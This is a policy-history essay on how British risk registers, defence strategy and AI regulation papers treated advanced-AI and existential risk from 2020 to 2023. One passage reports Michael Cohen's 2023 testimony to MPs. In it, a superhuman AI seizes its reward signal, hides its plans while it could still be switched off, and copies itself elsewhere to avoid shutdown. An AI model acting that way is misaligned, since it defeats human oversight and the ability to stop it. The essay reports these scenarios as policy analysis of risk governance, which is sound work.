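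The AI Council had also looked abroad, mostly comparing budgets. It noted in the Roadmap that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its national AI strategy up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022. On this evidence, few governments named misaligned AGI as a risk in their national strategies. The evidence is thin, however, because summaries of a strategy's main themes can miss a few sentences near the end, as summaries of Britain's strategy did.

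## Advanced AI in national risk, security and defence planning, 2020 to 2022

The National AI Strategy required the Office for AI to organise an assessment of long-term AI risk, but the government already had a process for assessing the most serious dangers to Britain. Every two years the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, compiled a classified National Security Risk Assessment with the help of other departments. It then published a less detailed version, the National Risk Register.

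Each risk on the classified list has a lead department, whose Secretary of State must plan for it. Including the risks of powerful AI on this list would have answered the Bishop of Chester's 2017 question about which part of government was responsible for them.

### How Britain ranks its risks

Departments look for dangers within their own policy areas. For each, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely variations. Independent experts review the scenario, the department scores it for likelihood and impact, and scientific advisers and ministers approve the result.

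HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) plots risks on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that a scenario will happen in the next year, and each level is about five times as likely as the one below. To score impact, officials rate seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine the ratings into one figure. The register includes only risks that could plausibly happen within two years.

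Two invented examples show how much that limit matters. In the first, a severe flood has a 5% chance of happening in any year and would kill 100 people each time. In the second, an AI disaster cannot happen for ten years because nobody has built the technology yet. In each of the following 20 years, it has a 0.1% chance of happening and would kill ten million people in Britain. Multiplying the chance of each event by the number of people it would kill gives the average number of deaths to expect.

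| | Severe flood | AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one in the next 2 years | About 10% | 0% |
| Average deaths to expect in the next 2 years | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one in the next 30 years | About 79% | About 2% |
| Average deaths to expect in the next 30 years | 150 | About 200,000 |

Only the flood is worth listing over a two-year period. The AI disaster will probably never happen, but its average toll over 30 years is more than a thousand times the flood's. Even if its annual chance were a hundred times lower, its average toll would be about 2,000, still far higher than the flood's. The AI Barometer's three-year limit had excluded most of this kind of danger, and the national assessment excluded even more.

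The example is weak because nobody can measure the 0.1%. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the target's weaknesses. A misaligned AI fits neither method well, because there are no past cases to count and no human attacker whose intentions an intelligence agency could study before the system exists. Officials would therefore have had little basis for choosing which column of the grid to put it in.

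The top level of the impact scale starts at roughly 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people could score as highly as one that killed everyone in the country.

The 2020 National Risk Register does not list AI among the 38 risks on its grid, though AI could worsen some of them, such as cyber attacks. It instead mentions AI in a passage on long-term trends, alongside subjects such as climate change and geopolitics, without estimating the likelihood or impact of these trends. The government expected AI and quantum technologies to change the economy and the nature of work, thought that much of this might be beneficial, and advised people to remain aware of the changes. The passage does not mention loss of control of AI.

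The public register does not fully show what officials were worried about. The 2019 classified assessment contained about 130 risks, which the government merged into broader groups for publication, partly because some were sensitive. AI could have been in the classified assessment without being named in the public register.

The short timescale also made sense because the register is mainly for people such as local emergency planners, who can prepare for a flood but can do nothing about AGI. But no other official process covered the longer period. *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that the register should be more than a list of bad things that can happen. It called for better risk management, in which analysts would have enough authority to anticipate shocks and so reduce them.

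### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Lords appointed a special committee on risk assessment and risk planning, chaired by Lord Arbuthnot. Its members included Martin Rees, Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee. The new committee heard 85 witnesses, and its case studies included AI, biosecurity and infrastructure. Toby Ord and researchers from CSER sent written evidence.

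*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021 by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, gives AI less prominence than several other dangers. It has separate sections on climate change, severe space weather, biological security and the pandemic, but not on AI. Its summary warns that people could misuse technologies "which could be used for good or ill". Neither that warning nor its recommendations for reforming the national risk assessment mention AI by name.

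The members may have said more in private. They read a version of the classified assessment, which they could not discuss in their report, and twice met ministers to suggest changes to it.

Much of their criticism of the method applies to AI anyway. Roger Hargreaves, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year limit by saying that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and that uncertainty grows over a longer one. This is true, but officials could have given wider ranges for distant risks instead of leaving them out. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the peers, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." He was criticising a process he helped run, since his own review was one of the last steps before ministers approved the assessment.

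Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute raised the related problem of a risk's "velocity", the speed at which it can go from unlikely to likely, which they considered a serious blind spot. Officials who review a technology every two years can miss a rapid advance in between, such as the one that produced AlphaGo.

The committee also thought that the grid could create false confidence. Without good statistics, an estimate of likelihood may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but the grid shows each risk at a single point. Piers Millett, a specialist in biological security, warned that people become preoccupied with likelihood and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to ignore.

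Two past failures made these criticisms more persuasive. In the 2017 register, the government expected a new infectious disease to kill up to 100 people in Britain, and Covid-19 killed far more. The 2008 and 2010 registers did not mention volcanoes. When Eyjafjallajökull erupted in Iceland in April 2010, the ash closed 300 airports in 12 countries. John Beddington, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that nobody had thought about the risk from Icelandic volcanoes, even though they erupt often. Officials were even more likely to overlook a danger with no such record.

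The committee wanted the assessment to look five years ahead, with a review every year and more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks. For chronic, unlikely or especially serious risks, it also wanted a 15-year assessment. One written in 2021 would have run to 2036, and respondents to the surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had described to MPs saw a small but real chance of human-level AI by then. The longer timeframe alone would therefore have given officials a reason to consider human-level AI.

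Another proposal was to group risks by the kind of management they need, using categories devised by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher. His "Pandora's box" category covers dangers of uncertain likelihood and impact whose damage would be irreversible, lasting and widespread. Advanced AI risk fits this category well, so officials could have used it to plan for that risk without claiming to know how likely it was.

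The committee's main idea was less helpful for AI. It wanted the country to prepare for the consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and broken supply chains, and to focus less on the cause of each. If an AI system brings down the electricity grid, hospitals need the same generators as they would after a storm. But unlike a storm, a misaligned system might go on causing harm and resist attempts to stop it. In the worst cases nobody would be left to recover, so the only useful preparation is prevention, which requires attention to the particular cause. The committee allowed for this by proposing a short separate list of risks that had very severe consequences or needed specialised plans, which could have included AI.

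It also noted that the government had no plans to use the findings of its new Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the national risk assessment. Boris Johnson had announced the office, led by Vallance, in June 2021 to study emerging technologies and look ahead for new ones. The officials best placed to notice rapid progress in AI therefore had no regular way to get it included in the assessment.

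Even if the government had added advanced AI to its list of risks, it could easily have done nothing further. A pandemic had been among the highest-priority security risks for a decade, yet a large exercise in 2016 found the government's plans insufficient for a severe one. The government published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018, but only one of its 48 pages dealt with implementation, and a year later the government disbanded the ministerial subcommittee meant to oversee it. Advanced AI had no such exercise or strategy.

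### The reply and the Resilience Framework

The Johnson government replied formally in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, but the Resilience Framework of 19 December 2022 shows more clearly what changed. In it, the UK Government (2022) described its most substantial review of the national risk assessment since the early 2000s, carried out with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The new assessment would look further ahead, include several scenarios for some risks, and distinguish more clearly between acute risks, such as a terrorist attack, and chronic ones that do harm over a long period. The government had already used the new method to update the assessment in 2022.

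These changes answered several of the committee's complaints. When peers debated its report on 12 January 2023, Baroness Neville-Rolfe said for the government that the main focus was now on the next five years, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). This was better than two years, but it still left out most of the period in which experts expected human-level AI. Rees said in the same debate that people were "still in denial" about a range of new "mega-threats", according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

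The framework's foreword, executive summary and action plan on risk mention "rapid technological change" but not AI. The UK Government also listed some of its plans for particular dangers, covering energy, climate change, supply chains and cyber attacks. It did not list the National AI Strategy, which made promises on catastrophic risk.

This omission means less than the one in the 2020 register, because the framework was about systems for handling any emergency. HSF Kramer's *Building resilience a top priority for the UK* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, called it "risk-agnostic". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had proposed its own reforms of risk management in *Future Proof*. Its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* (Ginns and Dannreuther, 2022) welcomed the framework as a first step and pointed out that Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister,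 had originally planned a full strategy.

The promise most relevant to AI was that the government would clarify by 2025 who was responsible for each risk in the national assessment, and that by 2030 every risk would have a clear owner, including complex and catastrophic ones. For this to apply to AI, officials first had to recognise it as one of those risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that AI was still missing from the acute risks in the 2023 register. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* later included a chapter on it.

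### AI as an advantage to win

Defence and foreign policy planners paid much more attention to AI than the risk assessors did, mostly because they wanted Britain to have more of it. In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, a plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the review presented British excellence in AI as central to becoming a "Science and Technology Superpower" by 2030. The Defence Command Paper, published the same month with plans for the armed forces, went further, saying that the speed and quality of AI could decide future wars.

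The review also expected intense competition over the rules for digital technology, and warned that hostile states were exploiting Britain's openness to obtain its research. These are dangers of Britain falling behind or of others misusing the technology, and a country that avoided them all could still build a system it could not control.

The review dealt with catastrophic risks mainly in its plans for resilience. The government committed to preparing for "low probability, catastrophic-impact events" and to reviewing how it assessed national risks. The all-party group for future generations claimed some credit for the second commitment. The first was broad enough to include advanced AI. But the Cabinet Office was responsible for the risk assessment, while the Ministry of Defence took up the review's ambitions for AI, so work on the two could easily have stayed separate. A few passages of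 the ministry's AI strategy brought them together.

### "Extreme and even existential risks"

The Ministry of Defence published that strategy on 15 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its aim was to become, for its size, the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in AI. It had four objectives:

1. Make defence ready for AI, through skills, data and computing.
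2. Adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage.
3. Strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security.
4. Shape the development of AI around the world to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The Ministry of Defence's existing AI was narrow. In May 2021 the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine learning system that analysed terrain and other information to speed up planning. Intelligence analysts used another system to identify objects in satellite images. There were more than 200 AI research programmes across defence, on subjects from swarming drones to predicting when equipment would need repair.

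Under the fourth objective, the ministry promised to keep a broad view of threats as it developed its security policies, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". It repeated the phrase in a later chapter and added that its risk management must acknowledge the uncertainty and adapt to it. It wanted its technical knowledge of where AI was heading to inform its wider strategy, and admitted that the most disruptive uses of AI are hard to predict.

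The ministry did not explain in either passage how AI could threaten humanity's existence. Its next examples were shortages of computer chips and deepfakes that could paralyse national decision-making. These could be very serious for Britain, but they are not existential risks in the sense Beckstead and Ord gave the term in 2014.

The gravest danger the ministry described was nuclear war. AI could help create new weapons of mass destruction, or make a crisis escalate at machine speed. It might also make war less likely, by helping leaders model a crisis and avoid miscalculation. The promise to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control was a response to this danger, and the ministry urged other nuclear states to make a similar one.

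The ministry came closer to describing loss of control when it discussed ordinary battlefields. It expected more forces to use AI, and some AI systems to behave unexpectedly because of a cyber attack, a fault or interactions between systems. It said malfunctions would be more likely if countries neglected safety in the rush to field new weapons. It also warned that less human involvement in, "or even control over", operations could set off spirals of violence. This resembles the passive loss of control that the House of Lords Library later described.

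Misalignment is harder to find in these passages. A diagram of levels of autonomy places "general AI" under the highest level, where a system makes independent decisions "within human-defined goals". That wording presupposes a solution to misalignment. The ministry also wrote that AI "is not itself a threat", because it is an enabling technology. This makes sense if the danger comes from hostile states or careless commanders, but it is hard to reconcile with an existential risk from a misaligned system, which would itself be the threat.

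The Ministry of Defence also made some useful practical commitments. It would study the strategic effects of AI through war games and hypothetical scenarios, and use the results to support the Office for Science and Technology Strategy. It would discuss codes of conduct with allies and talk to potential adversaries, to reduce the risk of accidental clashes. It would also look at how other fast, competitive industries, such as finance, limit shocks.

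The ministry planned to slow the spread of dangerous AI mainly by restricting the movement of hardware that greatly increases a system's capability. Shahar Avin had thought such hardware easier to regulate than algorithms. The ministry was thinking of hostile states and armed groups, but a government that knows where the most powerful hardware is can also find out who is training the most capable systems.

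The strategy's expectations of suppliers are the part closest to technical AI safety. The ministry would expect companies to follow the latest research on AI safety, on mathematical methods for verifying software, and on interpretability, the study of how a system works internally. It would also expect them to be open about their systems' limits and possible misuse, and to stay accountable throughout the systems' working lives, including during periodic stress tests. *Future Proof* had asked for lifelong stress-testing a year earlier. The ministry presented these expectations as principles for codes of conduct that it would develop with industry and academics, so companies did not yet have to meet them to win a contract.

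### Who was responsible, and the ethical principles

The ministry stated openly that AI had "no single overall owner" in defence. It divided the work among several bodies and officials:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Second Permanent Secretary and Vice Chief of the Defence Staff | Oversee the strategy and agree each organisation's plans |
| Defence Technology and Innovation Board | Take stock of progress each year and oversee a revised strategy after two years |
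| Defence AI and Autonomy Unit | Set policy on how defence develops and uses AI |
| Defence AI Centre | Lead on research and technical questions |
| Every part of defence | Respond formally to the strategy within six months |

This structure was more definite than the National AI Strategy's, because two of the most senior people in the ministry had to answer for the plan and it came with deadlines. But they were responsible for the whole strategy, and considering existential risks is not listed as anyone's specific task in the ministry's account of their duties. Only one of the four immediate priorities, the ministry's approach to responsible AI, was mainly about safety or ethics. The other three were better data, the new AI centre and a set of technical plans.

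The ministry set out that approach in a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published the same day. It contains five ethical principles, which the ministry developed with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI):

- **Human-centricity.** Staff must consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its working life.
- **Responsibility.** It must be clear which humans are accountable for a system and how they control it.
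- **Understanding.** The people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation.** Those responsible must reduce the risk of unfair or harmful results.
- **Reliability.** A system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The second and fifth principles are the most relevant to advanced AI. The ministry's principle of responsibility is much less strict than the Lords AI committee's proposed ban on giving AI the autonomous power to hurt people. The principle allows AI in weapons as long as humans remain accountable, and a commander can be accountable for a system without being able to predict what it will do.

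"Demonstrably reliable" is a demanding standard because whoever wants to use a system must prove that it is reliable. Its weakness is that, as Nick Jennings had told MPs, there was no general way to check systems that keep adapting. The ministry said it would rely on rigorous processes and apply its existing safety rules to AI. If it cannot show under those rules that a learning system is reliable, the principle should stop it from using the system, but officials under pressure to deploy the system might accept weaker proof.

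### What the advisers still found missing

Whittlestone and colleagues, who had commented on parts of earlier drafts, were pleased that the ministry had recognised existential risks. They wanted it to accept that increasingly powerful AI systems could cause unintended harm, in addition to the danger of adversaries misusing AI. The strategy had developed the point about unintended harm least.

Besides asking for safety specialists and a panel on extreme risks, the researchers proposed dividing responsibility more clearly, using the "three lines" model often found in large companies. The first line is the teams that run an activity and manage its risks. The second oversees how they do so, and the third checks both independently. In defence, the unit that wants a new AI system would be in the first line, so it could not be the only judge of whether the system was safe. The researchers thought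 the ethics advisory panel and the CDEI could help with the third line, provided outsiders had a more definite role.

They also pointed out that "AI" covers very different technologies. A simple statistical model that stays fixed after training is much easier to check than a system that keeps learning in use. They asked the ministry to decide in advance which uses were unacceptable and when the risks of AI would outweigh its benefits. Without such limits, people already working on a project with a timetable would make each decision.

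The researchers proposed a panel on extreme risks because the ministry could not assume that its existing experts would notice the largest dangers. Someone who can tell whether a drone will recognise a tank may know little about how AI could destabilise a nuclear stand-off. This gap in expertise was real, although the researchers had an interest in the proposal because they had offered to support the panel.

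### Whether adoption was the main purpose

There is a strong case that the strategy's main aim was to get AI into the armed forces faster. Three of its four objectives concern adoption or the industry behind it. Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, complained in his foreword that people spoke of AI "all too often" as a potential threat. The ministry wanted to develop and deploy algorithms faster than its adversaries, and told its staff to be prepared to tolerate more risk. It said its "immediate challenge" was to make sure that ethical issues and related policies did not "impede" its legitimate development of AI.

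That last statement treats ethics partly as an obstacle to manage. The ministry similarly argued that its responsible approach was the best way to adopt AI quickly, because companies and academics would be more willing to work with a customer they trusted. This argument supports safety only as long as safety also speeds up adoption.

The ministry's defenders can reply that adopting useful technology is a defence ministry's job, and that it would have been strange for it to write mainly about human extinction. It also had serious reasons for urgency, since Russia and China were investing heavily in military AI. Its focus on adoption does not mean that its safety commitments were insincere. It said that there must be no "race to the bottom" on safety, and recognised that military systems may need lower failure rates than commercial ones. An unreliable weapon would also do it more harm than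 unreliable software does to most buyers.

The strategy was mainly meant to promote the adoption of AI, but it had a larger difficulty. The Ministry of Defence cited competition with other countries both as the reason for haste and as an example of what could make AI dangerous. If every country hurries because its rivals might, they can all end up in a race that they sincerely oppose. Whittlestone and her co-authors suggested "strategic patience" as a partial remedy. By explaining how it avoided deploying AI too early, Britain could help to set international standards and make its adversaries less likely to field unsafe systems. This would work only if other countries believed that the ministry was willing to wait, and the strategy gave them much more evidence that it was in a hurry.

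## What became of the promises, autumn 2021 to March 2023

A month after the defence strategy came out, the government reported on how it was carrying out the civilian National AI Strategy. Slides on the Foundation for Science and Technology's website show that officials had promised the report would explain how the government would monitor and deliver that strategy, and how much it would invest in AI. The report was therefore the obvious place to record progress on long-term safety.

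The UK Government's AI Action Plan, published on 18 July 2022, listed more than 40 actions by departments and agencies, down to an update of an AI-based crop map of England. It did not mention AGI, catastrophic risk or any system for tracking AI progress. The table compares the promises of 2021 with the plan and other public evidence, including the UK Government's March 2023 White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

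| Promise in September 2021 | Action Plan, July 2022 | Other public evidence up to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks | Nothing | White Paper proposed a central team to assess AI risks |
| Evaluate technical expertise in government | Nothing | White Paper reported gaps in regulators' expertise |
| Evaluate research infrastructure | Review of computing capacity under way | £900 million announced for computing |
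| Set up horizon scanning by late March 2022 | Nothing | White Paper proposed a central horizon-scanning function |
| Work with defence, security and researchers on catastrophic risks | Listed the defence AI strategy, but not its passages on existential risk | Outside researchers had commented on drafts of the defence strategy |
| Use the National Security and Investment Act | Reported in operation | Ministers could screen purchases of AI companies from January 2022 |
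| Support safety through research on AI theory | Money for fellowships, doctoral training and ethics, but none specifically for controlling advanced AI | None in the White Paper |
| Consider AI as a top-level security issue | Nothing | A security review in March 2023 announced a taskforce on general-purpose models |

The plan's most revealing omission is horizon scanning. The deadline for that work had passed almost four months earlier, and if the government had met it, the progress report would probably have mentioned it. The plan does promise better monitoring, but only of the strategy's delivery and the size of Britain's AI industry.

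The Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the assessment of long-term risk, reported much other work. It had published research on how companies bring AI to market and how many businesses use it, announced funding for up to 2,000 scholarships on conversion courses, and written a policy paper on regulation. The item in the research budget closest to AI safety was an £8.5 million programme on ethics and regulation, run with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

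Officials may have done work on long-term risk that they didn't publish. Ministers described the plan as a showcase of action to "unleash AI innovation", which made it an unsuitable place to raise worries about AGI. The government would probably have kept an assessment secret if the security services had helped to write it. A few officials could also have followed AI research without a formal unit. But any unpublished work was probably small, because the White Paper presented horizon scanning and the assessment of AI risks as functions still to be built, and Ian Hogarth still found only one specialist in the most capable models in June 2023.

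The government also promised to update the Action Plan every year, but the plan's web page records no update after the day of publication. Readers therefore had no second edition in which to check what had happened to the missing items.

### The regulation paper of July 2022

On the same day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), a first sketch of the White Paper that the government had promised in its strategy to publish early that year. DCMS wanted existing regulators to make the rules for their own fields, based on how people used AI. It argued that a program carries different risks in different settings, and that a fixed central list of dangers would soon be out of date.

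Regulators would apply six principles. They would ensure that people use AI safely, that systems are secure and work as designed, and that they are suitably transparent and fair. An identifiable person or company would always be responsible for a system's results, and people would have a way to contest those results. The principles would have no legal force at first, and DCMS asked regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures before anything stricter.

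In 2022, ten months after the government promised to take the danger from AGI seriously, DCMS told regulators to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and not on "low or hypothetical" ones. This is sensible advice for a regulator deciding whether to burden a small company with paperwork, but it treats a hypothetical risk much like a low one. The danger from AGI was hypothetical because nobody had built it yet, and that was little evidence of how dangerous it would be.

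The two positions are compatible if regulators deal with today's products while central government watches for more distant dangers. But in the regulation paper, DCMS did not give central government that task and discussed coordination mainly as a way to spare businesses contradictory rules.

The paper also gives a good example of the difficulty with general-purpose models. DCMS imagined a start-up with a customer service product built on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text and can write on almost any subject. The start-up wanted to offer legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but feared the cost of complying with the rules. DCMS proposed that the relevant regulators coordinate their guidance.

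This would help the start-up, but it leaves out the company that built the model. If the model sometimes invented facts, the legal regulator would see bad legal advice, the financial regulator bad financial advice and the health regulator bad medical advice. Each would be dealing with a seller that had not trained the model and might be unable to correct it. The developer whose decisions caused the fault would be outside all three fields, and perhaps outside Britain.

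Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute later raised this problem with peers in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He saw advantages in regulating AI close to where people use it. But he pointed out that many of a general-purpose model's risks come from its developer's decisions, and that very few British regulators had the power to examine developers. Such models can also gain abilities suddenly, and other companies can retrain them in ways the original developer does not foresee.

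Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute defended the government's approach at the same hearing. Using a language model to write poetry carries different risks from using it to recommend medical treatment, he said, so existing regulators might still be best placed to write new rules. Some, such as the competition and data protection authorities, already work across the whole economy. But he accepted that regulators needed central help to understand what the models could do. Adam Leon Smith, an AI consultant quoted by Tech Monitor, also welcomed the British approach, and thought the government should wait a few months before deciding what else to do.

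Ostmann's argument works for harms that depend on the setting, but less well for a misaligned AGI, which could be dangerous because of its abilities and goals, whatever its intended use. It might even cause harm while its developer was testing it, before it had any official use for a regulator to assess.

### Three prime ministers and a review of computing

The ministers who made these promises soon left their jobs. Chris Philp, who had launched the AI strategy, resigned as technology minister on the day Boris Johnson announced his own resignation, 11 days before the two papers came out. Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, who signed the foreword to the Action Plan, left their posts when Liz Truss became Prime Minister in September. Michelle Donelan replaced Dorries and stayed when Rishi Sunak replaced Truss in October. In February 2023 Sunak put Donelan in charge of a new Department for Science,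 Innovation and Technology, which took over AI policy.

This turnover probably explains part of the delay to the White Paper, which the government had rescheduled for late 2022 and published on 29 March 2023. But the government had already missed its first deadline, in early 2022, while Johnson's ministers were still in place.

The government had asked for public comments on the regulation paper by 26 September, and more than 130 organisations and individuals replied. Many wanted more central coordination. The Alan Turing Institute had reached a similar conclusion in a report published the same day as the paper.

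The review of computing capacity, which the UK Government had promised in September 2021, continued through all the changes. The Turing Institute contributed a study of what AI researchers needed. By March 2023 ministers had announced £900 million for a national AI Research Resource and an exascale supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The White Paper does not connect this money with the review, but both concerned researchers' need for computing capacity.

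The sum was far larger than the £35 million a year that *Future Proof* had recommended for computing power, and its purpose was broader. Donelan emphasised that the supercomputer could run large AI models, and she set aside no share of it for safety. Academics could still use such a machine for safety research, so this was probably the most useful thing the government did for that research in these 18 months, although it had other reasons.

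### The Commons inquiry and the hearing of January 2023

On 20 October 2022, a few hours before Truss resigned, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI, UKAuthority reported. The committee wanted to examine biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Like the Commons inquiry of 2016, it did not list loss of control as a subject. According to UK Parliament, the deadline for written evidence was 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a large language model.

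By the first public hearing, on 25 January 2023, ChatGPT was famous. Greg Clark, who had announced the AI Sector Deal as a minister, chaired the session. He told witnesses that he had asked ChatGPT for three questions about regulating AI. Its questions covered ethics and transparency, jobs and the economy, and the balance between innovation and protection, and none was about losing control of AI. Clark found them uncannily close to the committee's own.

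The first two witnesses, both from Oxford, were Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering science, and Maike Osborne, the machine learning professor who had testified in 2016. She appears in the transcripts as Michael Osborne, but Exeter College, Oxford, where she is a fellow, calls her Maike.

Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Cohen about the risks of AI. He replied that superhuman AI, which he defined as AI better than people at almost any task, "could kill everyone" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2023). He compared it to an animal trained with treats. A dog will behave well to get treats unless it finds the cupboard where its owner keeps them, while a bear in the woods would take the bag of treats by force.

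Developers train some AI systems in a similar way, by giving them a signal that stands for success. A weak system can get the signal only by doing what people want, but a much stronger one could get more of it by seizing control of the process that sends it. It would then have a reason to use as much energy as possible to protect that control, which might leave too little for people to live on. Describing the task more carefully would not solve the problem, because Cohen's machine pursues the reward itself, unlike Stuart Russell's pi-calculating machine, which pursues the task it was given.

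The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system actually aims at its reward, rather than just keeping the habits the reward has taught it. The second is that it can outwit people in the real world, which is far messier than a game. The MPs mostly tested the second assumption. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, compared Cohen's fears with the idea that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at both fears, and only the one about AI had survived.

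Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative and co-chair of the all-party group on AI, asked why people could not "just pull the plug". Cohen said that today they could, but that a much cleverer system would hide its plans while it could still be switched off, and might copy itself to an unknown computer. He thought ordinary tests would not help much, for the same reason. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and moved on.

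Cohen proposed rules for one class of AI design, agents that plan over long periods using a learned model of the world. He did not want to ban AI, and he thought systems that only make predictions or imitate people did not carry this danger. Regulators could look at how developers had built a system without having to understand what was happening inside it. The government's approach was nearly the opposite, because the same design would face different rules in a hospital and a bank.

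Osborne approved of the government's definition of AI and told Clark that AI needed to be governed case by case. Later in the session, Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said but did not explain how to combine the two positions. One way would be to let existing regulators oversee most uses of AI and to ban a few designs everywhere.

Osborne also thought Cohen's "bleak scenario" was realistic. Human intelligence had let people change the face of the Earth and wipe out other species, such as the dodo, and a technology that captured the same ability could do the same to humans. Osborne worried most about an arms race between the United States and China and another among technology companies, and said Google had announced it would accept more risk to keep up with OpenAI. Computer Weekly led its report with this warning. Osborne wanted governments to try to gain time and hoped they could agree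 on limits, as they had for nuclear weapons.

### What had changed since 2016

Osborne's evidence had sounded very different in June 2016, when MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked mainly about work and about how to check what learning systems do. Osborne feared that the jobs automation created might pay less than those it destroyed. General-purpose AI seemed very distant to Osborne, and nobody asked what it might do.

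Her tone had changed more than her view of the timing. In 2023 she said that AI could match or far exceed human abilities this century, but not in the immediate future. She still thought AI was very far from human-level intelligence. She said that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a plaster and a pair of scissors, which almost any child could do.

She had changed her mind more about the pace of progress. In 2016 she had played down recent advances, but now she said language models had improved far faster than people had thought possible. Competition had also become central to her argument, because companies in a hurry might abandon safeguards they would otherwise keep.

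She also had a clearer way to explain misalignment than in 2016. She told MPs about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog was soon rescuing children every other day, until investigators found that it was pushing them in. She said an AI system pursues the goals people state, which may not be the goals they want.

Her record as a forecaster gives some reason for caution. In 2016 she had said that self-driving vehicles were "not a million miles away", and seven years later she was explaining why they had not arrived. She admitted that experts had been too optimistic about some kinds of AI and too pessimistic about others. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take 60 years or more.

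Graham Stringer was again on the committee, and this time he asked Osborne without apology whether people should be frightened of AI. The second panel that morning discussed medical scans and business productivity. The inquiry ran until May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, so these warnings came early in it and were not the committee's conclusion.

### The White Paper of March 2023

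Nine weeks later the government published its White Paper. It kept the main idea of the 2022 paper, that existing regulators would make rules according to how AI was used. It merged safety with security, reducing the six principles to five. The government expected to require regulators by law to consider these principles, but only later and only if necessary. Donelan ruled out a new AI regulator and, for the time being, new legislation.

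The largest change was a set of central functions inside government. One would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, decide which were most important and find risks that no regulator covered. It would draw on "skilled computer scientists", among others. The UK Government named "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among the "high impact but low probability" risks this function would monitor.

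This sentence is shorter than the 2021 passages and in some ways stronger. The earlier strategy had promised to assess catastrophic risks, whereas the White Paper openly linked AGI with existential risk. It also judged how likely the risk was, which the strategy had not. But it gave no figure, timescale or reason for "low probability", although the committee had just heard that human-level AI was quite possible this century. It also left out what could make AGI dangerous, which the strategy had indicated with the word "non-aligned".

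In 2021 the government gave the Office for AI the task of coordinating an assessment of long-term risk. In 2023 it proposed a firmer arrangement, in which the assessment would be a standing function with a risk register. But ministers did not say which unit would run it, who would answer for it or what it would cost. The government was also consulting on whether the functions it had proposed were the right ones, so the arrangement was still a proposal 18 months after the first promise.

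The White Paper illustrated the present dangers of AI with six risks: pornographic deepfakes, an AI assistant that recommends something dangerous, biased lending, devices that record people at home, disinformation and cyber attacks. It did not include loss of control among the present dangers.

The government wrote much more about foundation models, such as large language models, which learn from vast amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. It acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how these models work, what risks they pose and even what they can do. It called developers' work on alignment an important area of research. It also conceded the main weakness of its design, which was that language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit.

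After setting out the problem, the government decided that specific action would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It was also reluctant to make developers responsible for everything other companies might do with their models. A rule written in early 2023 could have aimed at the wrong thing, which is a fair argument for holding back. But if nobody knows what a system can do, a government that waits for evidence of harm will learn about the system's abilities only after they have caused damage.

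The government made a more concrete suggestion for monitoring, which was to measure the computing power that developers use to train language models and perhaps require them by law to report models above a certain size. It thought computing power much easier to assess and govern than data or talent. Shahar Avin had made almost the same comparison to the all-party group for future generations in 2018, at a meeting that few parliamentarians attended. The idea was now in a command paper, though officials may not have got it from him. The government asked for comments on the suggestion and warned that it would become less useful if powerful models were freely available.

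Long-term risk specialists were pleased with what they got. A Cambridge researcher quoted by CSER found the sentence on AGI encouraging and looked forward to advising the government, but warned that regulators would need enough money for their new work. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, CLTR welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules from products made for one sector.

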